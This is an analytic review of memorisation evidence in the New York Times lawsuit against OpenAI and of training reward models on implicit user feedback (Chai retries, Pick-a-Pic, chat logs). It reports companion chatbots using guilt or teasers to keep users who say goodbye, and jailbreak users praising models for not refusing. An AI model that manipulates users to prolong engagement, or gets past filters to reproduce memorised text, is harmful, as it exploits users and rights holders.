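The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Its complaint included 100 examples in which GPT-4 had produced several paragraphs of Times articles. Two months later, OpenAI (2024) replied in a motion to dismiss that people ordinarily could not use ChatGPT "to serve up Times articles at will". OpenAI said the newspaper had needed "tens of thousands of attempts to generate the highly anomalous results", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024). OpenAI also accused the Times of exploiting a bug, according to Axios' *OpenAI says NYT "hacked" ChatGPT to produce allegedly infringing results* (2024).

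The Times answered in March 2024 that GPT-4 had reproduced articles when given only their first few words or sentences. It argued that it had done nothing wrong by detecting OpenAI's copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024).

Both sides could be right. If the examples took tens of thousands of attempts, ordinary readers would rarely see such outputs. But Hayes and colleagues' results for emails the model had not seen in training suggest that even this many attempts would almost never produce several paragraphs of an article by chance. Only text that was not in the prompt counts as evidence of memorisation. A match also does not show where the developer got the article, since other websites may have copied it.

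Without the prompts and outputs behind the 100 examples, outsiders cannot tell how many attempts each example took or how many articles the Times tried without success. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still asking the court for those prompts and outputs in March 2026.

### The evidence in 2026

The judge let the case go forward in March 2025, and several other publishers have joined it. In September 2026, both sides asked him to decide central questions without a trial. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites four kinds of test.

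| Test | Size | Text reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Search of real ChatGPT conversations | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim passages |
| Prompts about 710 random articles | over 68,000 answers | none |
| Adversarial prompts aimed at 19 articles | over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Publishers' own attempts to force copying | over 250 million prompts | parts of under 2.6% of works |

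Twenty-four passages in 20 million conversations is about one per 830,000 conversations. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 such passages. They would probably be short, since the longest the experts found were 29 and 43 words. The publishers' experts calculated rates as low or lower.

The publishers nevertheless dispute the sample, and in July they jointly asked the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on it (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations so that nobody could search them, and of replacing millions of the logs they had requested. The measured rate would still be about right if the missing conversations resembled the rest, but too low if people who obtained articles were more likely to delete their chats.

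Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text. The first expert reports identified 68 alleged reproductions in 108 million conversations, apparently the two sets combined, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. This suggests that verbatim copies were rare even before the filter.

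The publishers' 250 million prompts tested what the models could be made to produce, and some used models and settings that ChatGPT's users cannot access. OpenAI stresses that the experts extracted text from under 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those works. For a 1,000-word article, 4.4% is 44 words. But the Times alone is suing over about 6 million articles, and 2.6% of them would be roughly 157,000. The models could also have reproduced a few articles at much greater length than the average.

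The judge had not ruled by 2 November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The publishers have not yet asked for judgment against OpenAI over ChatGPT's outputs, because they want a decision on the disputed logs first.

### Ordinary exposure and extractability

The case depends on the difference between ordinary exposure, the chance that a normal user encounters copied text, and extractability, whether anyone can get the model to produce it at all. The 24 passages in real conversations measure exposure, while the forced attempts and the book experiments measure extractability.

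Exposure matters most for market harm. OpenAI's defence is fair use, an American rule that permits some copying without permission, and one of its four factors is the effect on the market for the original. OpenAI argues that rare, short copies cannot replace a newspaper, and compares the 4.4% with the 16% of a book's text that plaintiffs extracted in the earlier Google Books case, which Google won. But a low rate of verbatim copying would not settle the issue, because the publishers also argue that ChatGPT answers questions readers used to bring to their sites.

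Extractability matters more for whether the model itself contains a copy. A German court found that a model can contain one, in a case brought by the music rights society GEMA against OpenAI, which has appealed. In two American cases from 2025, against Anthropic and Meta, the judges found that training can be fair use. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the writers who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. They add that courts may distinguish between text that takes a jailbreak to extract and text that a simple request produces.

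How rarely an output appears also doesn't determine whether it infringes copyright. OpenAI itself treats infringement as a separate question in its brief, one that would require comparing the output with the article.

Exposure indicates how many people will receive memorised text without looking for it, and extractability indicates what a determined person can obtain. The danger of extraction depends on the text. Someone who spends $120 to extract a novel could have bought it for much less. But Hayes and colleagues note that an attacker can often check outside the model whether a private phone number is real. One correct number among thousands of wrong ones may then be enough.

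A filter on a chatbot's answers can block almost all memorised text, but the text remains in the model, and anyone who gets around the filter may still be able to extract it.

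## Retries on Chai and image choices in Pick-a-Pic as training labels

Chai is the clearest public example of a company training on its users' retries. On this companion app, people chat with AI characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In March 2023, Irvine and colleagues described how Chai turned retries into labels for a reward model and reported how live users responded.

Their paper is an unpolished preprint. Some results still read "X%", one table appears twice, and the text contains a reminder to add a line of discussion. The formula for one label assigns both 0 and 1 to the same reply. The live trials were still large enough to be informative, but some details are missing.

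### How Chai turned retries into labels

Chai's chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The company had trained it further on novels because conversational data had made its replies bland. For each user message, the chatbot generated four replies, and a much smaller reward model chose which one to show. The chatbot stayed the same, so any improvement came from choosing better among its replies.

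The training data came from 50 million partial conversations in the app's logs. Each ended with a chatbot reply, and the logs recorded whether the user regenerated that reply, how many messages the user sent afterwards, and any star rating. A full conversation produced one partial conversation per chatbot reply, so there were far fewer than 50 million full conversations.

The retry label is 0 if the user regenerated the reply and 1 otherwise. The reward model learns to predict this label from the reply and the conversation before it. Training does not compare a discarded reply with its replacement, so Chai's method does not need preference pairs.

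Irvine and colleagues also tried a "conversation continues" label, which is 1 if the user sent at least a set number of further messages. Requiring two messages worked better than requiring one. A combined label is 1 only if the conversation continued and the user did not retry the reply.

The researchers randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without a reward model and usually tracked them for 12 hours. Reward models trained on 12 million examples made conversations longer by an average of 51% with the "continues" label and 21% with the retry label, up from 9% for the retry label with 1.5 million examples.

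Star ratings helped less. The app asked for a rating on 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 10%. One that predicted four stars lengthened them by 1%, within the margin of error. Because most replies got four stars, the useful information was mostly in the ratings below three.

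### Three labels over 30 days

The main comparison followed new users for 30 days. One group had no reward model, and each of the other three had a reward model trained on a different label. Retention is the share of users active on the 30th day after their first conversation. The table gives changes relative to the group without a reward model.

| Label | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention |
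|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Not retried | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 100 of 1,000 users would have kept using the chatbot without a reward model, a 30.3% gain means about 130 kept using it with the reward model in place. The paper does not give the actual starting figure.

Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 percentage points. If these margins are standard errors, all three labels clearly improve retention over using no reward model. The retry label leads the "continues" label by 12.6 points, about twice the uncertainty in that difference, so the lead is probably real. The combined label leads the retry label by only 5.6 points, which could easily be chance.

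The label that lengthened conversations most therefore did least to bring people back. This may be because a question or cliffhanger can prompt a user to send one more message without making the app more enjoyable. A retry usually means the user disliked a reply enough to act on it, and avoiding such replies may matter more for whether the user returns. The trial did not test this explanation.

The retry label also had no clear advantage at reducing retries. It cut them by 7.9%, compared with 8.7% for the "continues" label, though the paper gives no margins and the gap may be noise. If retries were easy to predict from the text, a reward model trained to avoid them should have reduced them the most. Many retries may instead come from curiosity or a wish for variety.

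Conversation length is also an imperfect measure of reply quality. The researchers excluded conversations of more than 100 messages so that a few very long ones wouldn't dominate the average, but this also removed any conversation that good replies had carried past 100. Chai limited non-paying users to 70 messages a day, and when someone reached that limit, the "continues" label would have marked the last replies as failures, however good they were. Slower replies also shortened conversations, by 3% for one second of added delay and 6% for two.

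The retry label lengthened conversations by 21% in the short trial but by only 3.6% in the 30-day trial. The short trial included existing users as well as new ones, and the reward models may have differed in size. Only one trial compared the three labels on retention, so their ranking needs to be confirmed in another.

### What each label misses

A reply that drives a user away gets the same retry label, 1, as a reply the user loved, because the user doesn't press retry in either case. The next table applies the paper's definitions to four situations.

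| What the user does after a reply | Continues | Not retried | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes back and keeps chatting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Regenerates it, then keeps chatting | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves out of boredom | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves because dinner is ready | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The "continues" label marks a reply as bad if the user gets bored and leaves, but it marks a reply the user regenerated as good as long as more messages follow. The combined label marks both replies as bad, which may be why it had the highest retention. However, it also marks a good reply as bad if the user left for an unrelated reason, such as dinner.

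### A user who stops at the first good answer

A user who keeps pressing retry probably stops at the first acceptable answer, which need not be the best one available. A user who runs out of patience may even settle for an answer worse than one they rejected earlier.

Suppose answer quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, and a user keeps the first answer that scores at least 7. If the user rejects two answers, they keep the third, whatever its quality. An engineer then pairs the kept answer with each discarded one and labels the kept answer as preferred. The table shows what happens in 100 sessions on average.

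| How the session ends | Sessions | Pairs | Inverted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer is good enough | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Second answer is good enough | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Third answer is good enough | 14.7 | 29.4 | 0 |
| User settles for a third answer below 7 | 34.3 | 68.6 | 34.3 |

Each answer has a 70% chance of falling below 7, so all three fall below 7 in about 34% of sessions (0.7³). In those sessions the kept answer is no better on average than the two discarded ones, and each pair has a 50% chance of being inverted, with the worse answer labelled as preferred. Per 100 sessions, that makes 34.3 inverted pairs out of 119, or about 29%.

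The wrong pairs do less damage than it might seem, because the settled sessions also produce an equal number of pairs that are right by luck. With enough data, the two kinds would cancel out. A reward model would still learn that answers above 7 are better than those below, but it would treat all answers below 7 as about equally good.

But the data would contain no comparison between two answers above 7, because the search always stops at the first one. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn what makes an answer acceptable without learning what makes it excellent. If users had different thresholds, their choices would supply some of the missing comparisons.

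Labelling each answer separately, as Chai did, moves the errors to the 1 labels. Every discarded answer in the example is below 7, so all the 0 labels are correct, but 34% of the 1 labels belong to answers that the user only settled for.

### Heavy retriers supply more of the data

In the same example, the 49% of sessions that reach a third answer produce 82% of the pairs. The 30% of users who like the first answer produce none.

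People who are hard to please therefore have more influence on the reward model. A user with a threshold of 9 supplies an average of 1.71 pairs per session, 43% of which are inverted. A user with a threshold of 5 supplies 0.75 pairs, 17% of which are inverted. If the two kinds of user were equally common, those with a threshold of 9 would contribute about 70% of the data and most of the errors.

By contrast, a patient user with a threshold of 7 who is willing to draw ten answers supplies 2.24 pairs per session, but only 6% are inverted because they rarely settle. A long run of retries may therefore come from a patient user whose choices are reliable or from a demanding one who eventually gave up.

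An engineer can reduce the influence of users who retry many times by using only one pair per session. If the engineer pairs the kept answer only with the one just before it, about 25% of pairs in the example are inverted, down slightly from 29%.

The preferred answer in these pairs is also always the newest. If a company serves retries from a different model or at a higher temperature, the reward model may learn to favour the style of the retries, even when users accepted them only because they were tired of retrying.

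### Users who leave or never react

If the users who settled in the example had closed the app instead, the log would look much the same, with three answers and no further retry. An engineer who took the last answer as the user's choice would create the same inverted pairs.

Further messages can help separate these cases. If every dissatisfied user left and every satisfied user wrote back, the engineer could discard the sessions that ended without another message. That would leave about 50 pairs per 100 sessions, all correct. But the filter doesn't help if dissatisfied users settle for a reply and keep chatting. It also discards sessions from satisfied users who got what they wanted and left.

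*Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) notes that implicit feedback is harder to interpret in generative systems than in web search, because users are more likely to abandon a session. Search engines can learn from clicks, skipped results and the time people spend on a page.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, set out the problem formally. They use copying an answer as their example:

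recorded copy = liked the answer × acted on it

Both terms on the right are either 0 or 1, so a user who copied an answer must have liked it. If they didn't copy it, they may have disliked it or had no reason to copy it. People may copy useful facts but rarely copy a reply from a casual conversation, however much they enjoy it. A reward model that treats uncopied answers as bad would undervalue casual conversation.

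A retry often means the user disliked the reply, but the absence of a retry is only weak evidence that they liked it. Suppose users dislike 30 of 100 replies and retry only 10 of those. The retry label then marks 90 replies as good, including 20 that users disliked. If users never retry in some kind of conversation, every reply there is labeled good. This is selection bias, because the chance that a user reacts depends on the conversation as well as on the reply's quality.

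Wang and colleagues propose training two models together, one to estimate whether a user liked an answer and the other to estimate whether the user would act on it. They prove that this removes the bias if the estimates are right, but checking the estimates requires assumptions or data beyond the log. For example, if users copy an answer 20% of the time, perhaps only 20% like it and all of them copy it, or perhaps everyone likes it and 20% copy it. The researchers tested the method on ordinary ratings converted into simulated user behaviour, so its performance on real logs remains uncertain.

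### Pick-a-Pic asks users to compare

Asking users to compare two outputs avoids much of this guesswork. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a free web app that generated images from text. The app showed two images for each prompt, and the user chose the better one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new sample for another comparison, and this continued until the user changed the prompt.

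By the time of the paper, the app had collected 968,965 rankings from 6,394 users and 66,798 prompts. The researchers trained a reward model called PickScore on a filtered version of this data with about 584,000 examples. For ties, training pushes PickScore towards giving each image a 50% chance of being preferred.

PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing, on a measure that gives partial credit for ties. Kirstain et al. call this performance superhuman, but the experts were their friends and colleagues, who did not know what the original user had hoped to see. When PickScore chose the best of 100 generated images, human raters preferred its choice to an ordinary single image 71% of the time.

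This design removes the settling error from the worked example. If two images have qualities of 3 and 5, a careful user picks the one with 5, even though neither reaches 7. Two excellent images can appear side by side, so the data can show which is better. The preferred image isn't always the newest, and a user who leaves makes no further choices. A user with no preference can say so instead of picking at random.

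### What direct comparison leaves unsolved

Each choice in Pick-a-Pic depends on the previous one, because the winner of one comparison appears in the next. Users made about 15 choices per prompt on average. If they always chose the better image, a new image would win the first comparison half the time but the 15th only one time in 16. On average, only about three different images would win any of the 15 comparisons.

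Fifteen rankings therefore contain less information than 15 comparisons between fresh pairs. If a strong image has an odd feature, such as an unusual colour scheme, the reward model is trained on many comparisons in which the image with that feature wins. Kirstain and colleagues gave less weight to examples from prompts that appeared often. This stops one prompt from dominating the training, but the comparisons within a prompt are still not independent.

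*Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that users of the app saw a new image only after ranking the current two, unless they changed the prompt. Someone who disliked both might have clicked on either just to see another. Kirstain and colleagues banned people who judged unreasonably fast, but acknowledge that some users may still have chosen carelessly.

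The researchers recruited participants through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit and required a Gmail or Discord account, so the participants were not a random sample of the public or of people who generate images. They limited each user to 1,000 interactions at first and raised the limit from time to time. At the initial limit, 969 people, or 15% of the users, could have supplied all the rankings. The paper does not report how concentrated the choices were.

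Users also wrote their own prompts. This made the data more realistic than captions written for photographs, since people often want images of things that can't be photographed. But it also meant that the dataset included whatever users liked to generate, including sexual content. The researchers blocked prompts containing words from a list and banned some users, but acknowledged that some explicit images and prompts remained.

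### Sexual content and bias in the preferred images

Abdel Magid and colleagues examined the preferred images in ten random samples of 1,000 examples from the training data. They found that this filtering had missed child sexual abuse material, pornography and sexualised images of women and girls. Some of the prompts had not asked for anything sexual. One mentioned only a woman's nationality and hair colour but produced a naked figure, which a filter that checks the words of the prompt could not catch. The Pick-a-Pic team took the dataset offline after the researchers reported the material.

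The audit shows what a reward model would learn to favour, but it doesn't show that users preferred explicit images to others, because the researchers examined only the winning images. If an image model often shows women undressed when the prompt doesn't ask for it, both images in a pair may be explicit, and one will still win unless the user declares a tie.

Tests of PickScore itself give stronger evidence of an effect. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), image models tuned with PickScore produced more explicit images, even from innocent prompts, than models tuned with HPSv2, a reward model trained on other preference data. Both sets trained on Pick-a-Pic prompts, so the training prompts alone cannot explain the difference.

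Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, measured the effect by sex. They generated images of people doing everyday things, such as holding a phone, then adjusted the random noise each image starts from to raise its score. With PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as at least mildly sexual rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 points for men. This was the largest increase among the reward models they tested.

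PickScore began as a version of CLIP, a general model that matches images with text. In the same test, CLIP raised the share of flagged images less than PickScore did, which suggests that the preference data contributed to the effect. The test does not show how much of the effect came from users' tastes and how much from the images they had to choose between.

Other preference datasets have different biases. ImageReward and HPS, which learned from other people's choices, turned more than 80% of images of Black people into images that a classifier labelled as White. Replacing Pick-a-Pic with another dataset could therefore reduce one problem and worsen another.

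Evidence of a general preference for women in Pick-a-Pic is weaker. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) compared how often users preferred images of women and men performing the same action. Users preferred images of women more often for 11 of the 18 verbs with enough data. If each verb were a coin toss, women would come out ahead on at least 11 about 24% of the time.

Researchers kept using Pick-a-Pic after its problems became known. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) acknowledged that the dataset contains explicit prompts but trained on its second version to make the results comparable with earlier work. It took the prompts for its study with human participants from a different dataset.

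### Is engagement the right target?

Even with better labels, a company still has to decide what to aim for. Irvine and colleagues argue that a social chatbot's purpose is to entertain, so the natural test is whether people keep talking to it and come back. Returning is at least the user's own choice. Comparing the chatbot's replies with reference answers would penalise creativity, and paid raters are slow, expensive and may disagree about what is engaging.

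According to its timeline, Chai AI began training the chatbot itself in May 2023 to make sessions less likely to end. A month later, it introduced a reward model trained on 100 million signals to reduce retries and lengthen sessions. By November 2025, the stated goal of its research on larger models was to increase revenue and screen time.

The main objection is that people may also keep replying because a chatbot has provoked or pressured them. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, using logs from Meta's BlenderBot. They drew 20 candidate replies and chose the one that scored highest on a given signal, much as Chai did with four. The table shows how human raters judged the chosen replies against BlenderBot's normal ones, and how often another language model labelled replies controversial or unfriendly.

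| Signal used to choose replies | Win rate minus loss rate | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replied | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User wrote at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User responded with joy and at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies that were likely to get any response did not improve quality and increased controversy. Chai's "continues" label is almost the same signal when it requires only one further message. Choosing replies likely to get a joyful response improved quality and halved the share of controversial replies. The percentages probably come from about 200 replies per signal, so the smaller differences in unfriendliness could be due to chance. Pang and colleagues caution that avoiding controversy may prevent serious conversations, for example about injustice.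 Their joy signal depends on the words of the user's next message, and a retry alone does not provide any.

Companion apps also use pressure when people try to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp had an AI model hold short chats on six apps and then say goodbye. On five of them, an average of 37% of the replies to the goodbye used tactics such as guilt or hints at something the user would miss. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, at 13.5%, and the sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, never used these tactics. So training for engagement does not always produce the most manipulative app, though the study does not show what caused the differences.

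In an experiment with 1,161 American adults, people whose chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them sent an average of 3.6 further messages, compared with 0.23 for those who received a plain goodbye. Curiosity explained much of this effect, and anger explained part of the response to other tactics, but enjoyment explained none of the extra messages. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave.

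A reward model trained on the "continues" label would score these extra messages as successes. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. A company that trains for long conversations could therefore lose users, which is consistent with the gap between conversation length and retention in Chai's trial.

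Retention is a better target than length for this reason, but it similarly fails to distinguish people who return because they enjoy a chatbot from people who return because they have come to depend on it. A company could learn more by asking a random sample of users, some weeks later, whether they were glad they had spent time with the chatbot. Irvine and colleagues did not report such a survey.

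In April 2025, lawmakers asked Chai's chief executive what the company was doing to protect minors' mental health, in a letter published by Senator Padilla's office (2025). In July 2026, Chai AI (2026) reported that its founder considered the latest version of the app the safest yet.

In October 2026, New York restricted 12 kinds of companion features for users under 18. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo cited chatbots that used guilt to keep young people talking.

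The European Commission proposed a law in September 2026 that would bar chatbots available to minors from simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) asks how a provider could test for harm that may only emerge over time. A trial like Chai's would not be enough, because Chai recorded whether users came back after 30 days but not how the app had affected them.

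## Follow-up messages in public chat logs as preference data

Pressing the retry button shows that a user wanted another answer but not why. People who type a follow-up message often give the reason by thanking the chatbot, complaining, or rephrasing their question. Web search researchers were already learning from rephrased queries twenty years ago.

### Reworded searches

In *Query Chains*, Radlinski and Joachims (2005) studied people who search, find nothing useful and try again with different words. For example, visitors to Cornell University's library site who wanted the Lexis Nexis database often typed "Lexis Nexus" first. If someone clicks a result after the second search, they probably wanted to see it after the first. Radlinski and Joachims therefore recorded that result as a better match for the first search than the results the person had skipped.

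They compared these inferences with the opinions of human judges, using Google searches by 16 people. When the person had clicked nothing after the first search, the judges agreed with the inference 84.5% of the time, almost as often as two judges agreed with each other (86.4%). When the person had clicked something, agreement fell to 68.0%, perhaps because the first search had partly succeeded.

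Nearly every inferred preference was for a lower-ranked result over a higher-ranked one, so a model trained on this data could satisfy almost all of them by simply reversing the original order. Radlinski and Joachims prevented this by requiring the new ranking to give credit for a high original position. In a live test on the library's site, clicks favoured the new ranking in 32% of searches and the old one in 20%.

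Random mistakes did less damage. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback* (2005), the same two researchers simulated users who misjudged search results to varying degrees. The ranking improved less as the share of wrong preferences rose from 5% to 48%, but it still improved.

### Finding feedback in conversations

Researchers can draw the same inference from chat logs. A user who rewords a request was probably unhappy with the first answer, and one who writes "thanks" was probably satisfied. Researchers have tested this on two large public datasets, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations with 25 models, collected from a site where people compare chatbots. WildChat was collected from a service that gave users free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for their logs, and its conversations are longer and closer to everyday use than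 those in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* sorts feedback into five categories: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error with a correction, pointing out an error without one, asking for missing information, and praise. One of its researchers read 300 LMSYS conversations and excluded those that were offensive or not in English. Feedback appeared in 77 of the remaining 223 conversations, with 101 cases in all: 37 rephrased requests, 31 errors pointed out with or without a correction, 24 requests for missing information, and 9 cases of praise.

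*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* uses the same categories but labels every user message after the first. In its sample of 34 WildChat conversations, 165 of the 179 later messages it tabulates contained feedback. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 WildChat conversations for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. It found feedback in only 12.8% of the conversations.

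Differences in how feedback is defined probably explain much of this gap. Many ordinary follow-up questions could count as requests for missing information, which the five-category scheme treats as negative feedback. In one LMSYS conversation, a chatbot explained how it worked and the user asked whether they could build one on their own computer. The automatic detector in *Naturally Occurring Feedback* marked the user's question as feedback, but the human reader considered it a new question.

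That detector, an open model called Mixtral, flagged 134 passages in the hand-labelled conversations, but only 58 matched the 101 cases the human had found. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* gave GPT-4o-mini a better prompt with worked examples. When the model labelled every message in a conversation, 61% of the feedback it flagged was real, but it found only 36% of the real feedback.

GPT-4 did better with the WildFeedback criteria. Its agreement with human experts was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Shi and colleagues describe this as similar to human performance. Complaints may be harder to detect because they take more forms than praise does.

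Complaints are also far more common than praise. Mixtral extracted 173,859 examples of feedback from the LMSYS logs, with about 15 negative examples for each positive one. Users have more reason to correct a model than to thank it, because a correction can get them a better answer. Shi and colleagues warn that their dataset may therefore reflect a dissatisfied minority of users.

### Whether the next answer is better

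*Naturally Occurring Feedback* suggests turning a rephrased request into a preference pair, assuming that the second answer is better than the first. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* partly tested this assumption by using a reward model to compare the chatbot's replies immediately before and after negative user feedback in 1,000 LMSYS exchanges.

When the reward model was given both of the user's messages, it scored the next reply higher than the previous one 58% of the time. If its scores are right, an engineer who always labelled the next reply as preferred would mislabel about 42% of these pairs. In WildChat, where the chatbots were stronger, the next reply scored higher 74% of the time.

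When the reward model was given only the user's original request, it preferred the next LMSYS reply just 25% of the time. A chatbot's second reply may make sense only as part of the conversation, whereas a search result is the same page whichever query finds it. If a user asks for a chart and then for a label on its axis, the second reply may contain only the label. Treating that reply as the better answer to the first request would train the model to leave out the chart.

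### What users praise

Training on praised answers can be risky, even if it seems safer than guessing from complaints, because users sometimes praise a chatbot for doing what it should have refused to do. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* scored the toxicity of user messages from two chat logs. The sample from each log had 1,000 messages that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 chosen at random. In both logs, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read these messages and found that users tended to praise the chatbot for not refusing an inappropriate request.

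They also scored the quality of the prompts, using a rubric from earlier work. In the LMSYS logs, prompts that led to praise had the lowest average quality. Many came from people trying to jailbreak the model, who used praise to encourage it to go further. A pipeline that counts this praise as approval would train the model on successful jailbreaks.

In WildChat, by contrast, prompts that led to praise had the highest average quality. The paper's introduction makes the general claim that praise goes with poorer prompts, but its data support this only for LMSYS. The difference may come from the users. People visit the LMSYS site to test chatbots, and some try to break the safeguards. WildChat users more often had a task to finish and may have been grateful for help with a difficult one.

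Refusals were rare in both logs, at about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat. They were no more common before complaints than elsewhere, so most complaints were about poor answers. However, these figures are for older chatbots. The LMSYS conversations were mostly with Vicuna-13B, a small open model, and the WildChat ones with GPT models from 2023.

### Training on the feedback

*Naturally Occurring Feedback* trained three models on 8,448 praised replies from LMSYS. In these first results, a human rater preferred the trained models' answers to those of the untrained versions 69% to 81.5% of the time, depending on the model.

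Much of this gain did not depend on praise. For the largest model, Mistral 7B, GPT-4 preferred the trained version's answers 78% of the time after training on praised answers, and 75% of the time after training on the same number of random LMSYS chats. The untrained models had never learned to hold a conversation, so almost any chat data would help. Adding complaints through KTO, which trains on single answers marked good or bad, raised the figure to 79%. The test questions came from a general collection, so they would not show whether the model had become more willing to answer harmful requests.

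*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* tested the idea on Mistral 7B and on Vicuna 7B, which was already a chatbot. Besides using KTO, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write new replies for the models to imitate. The table shows their results with WildChat data. MT-Bench is a set of 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench contains longer, harder requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

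| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original replies, marked good or bad (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies where the user had complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

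KTO helped Mistral, which had the most room to improve, but barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score. With LMSYS data, Vicuna's WildBench score fell further, to 21.3. Imitating a stronger model helped much more, even on random requests.

Showing GPT-4o-mini the user's complaint gave the best MT-Bench scores in the table and the worst WildBench scores among the three kinds of new replies. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests are already clear and detailed, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely.

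Shi and colleagues also had GPT-4, a stronger model, summarise what each dissatisfied user seemed to want and then write a reply to match. They paired GPT-4's reply, as the preferred answer, with the reply the user had complained about, as the rejected answer. After training on these pairs, Microsoft's small Phi 3 model raised its win rate from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a standard test that corrects for length.

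Much of the gain may again come from GPT-4's writing. Phi 3 reached 32.5% when Shi and colleagues trained it on UltraFeedback, which contains no user feedback and whose replies GPT-4 wrote and judged. Qwen 2 did slightly better with UltraFeedback than with WildFeedback. A second version, in which each model wrote both replies in a pair, gives clearer evidence for user feedback. In that version, WildFeedback beat UltraFeedback on AlpacaEval 2 for all three models tested, by 1.3 to 4.3 points.

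### Signals from behaviour

Developers can also learn from behaviour that users never meant as feedback, but the choice of signal matters. When Pang and colleagues selected BlenderBot replies that were likely to get any response, the selected replies were more controversial.

As a control, the researchers instead chose the reply to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability. Controversial replies were then no more common than usual, which shows that the response signal caused their increase. Replies that asked the user for information rose from 32.5% to 47.5% with the response signal, but they also rose to 43% in the control, so most of that increase probably came from choosing among 20 candidates.

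Richer data can give a developer a better idea of what users think of an answer. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and tracked their gaze through webcams as they read chatbot answers. In about half of the tasks, the workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred.

Models given only the text predicted these choices correctly about 55% of the time, little better than guessing. With mouse and gaze data, accuracy rose to 64%. People tended to spend longer on answers they liked and read further into them. The 64% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful measurements using the full dataset, including the test cases. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%.

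They then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. The table shows how much each kind of label improved the models' answers, as scored by GPT-4.1-mini on a ten-point scale.

| Source of the preference labels | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.12 |
| Mouse movements, without gaze | 0.35 |
| Gaze, without mouse movements | 0.11 |
| Both | 0.19 |
| The workers' stated choices | 0.11 |

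Mouse data alone gave the largest gain, although the predictor that also used gaze was more accurate. Chang and colleagues suspect that the trained models picked up noise from the webcams. Predicted preferences also worked better than the choices they were meant to predict, which is surprising. The researchers point to the training method, which gave more weight to confident predictions, while workers' stated choices included no measure of confidence.

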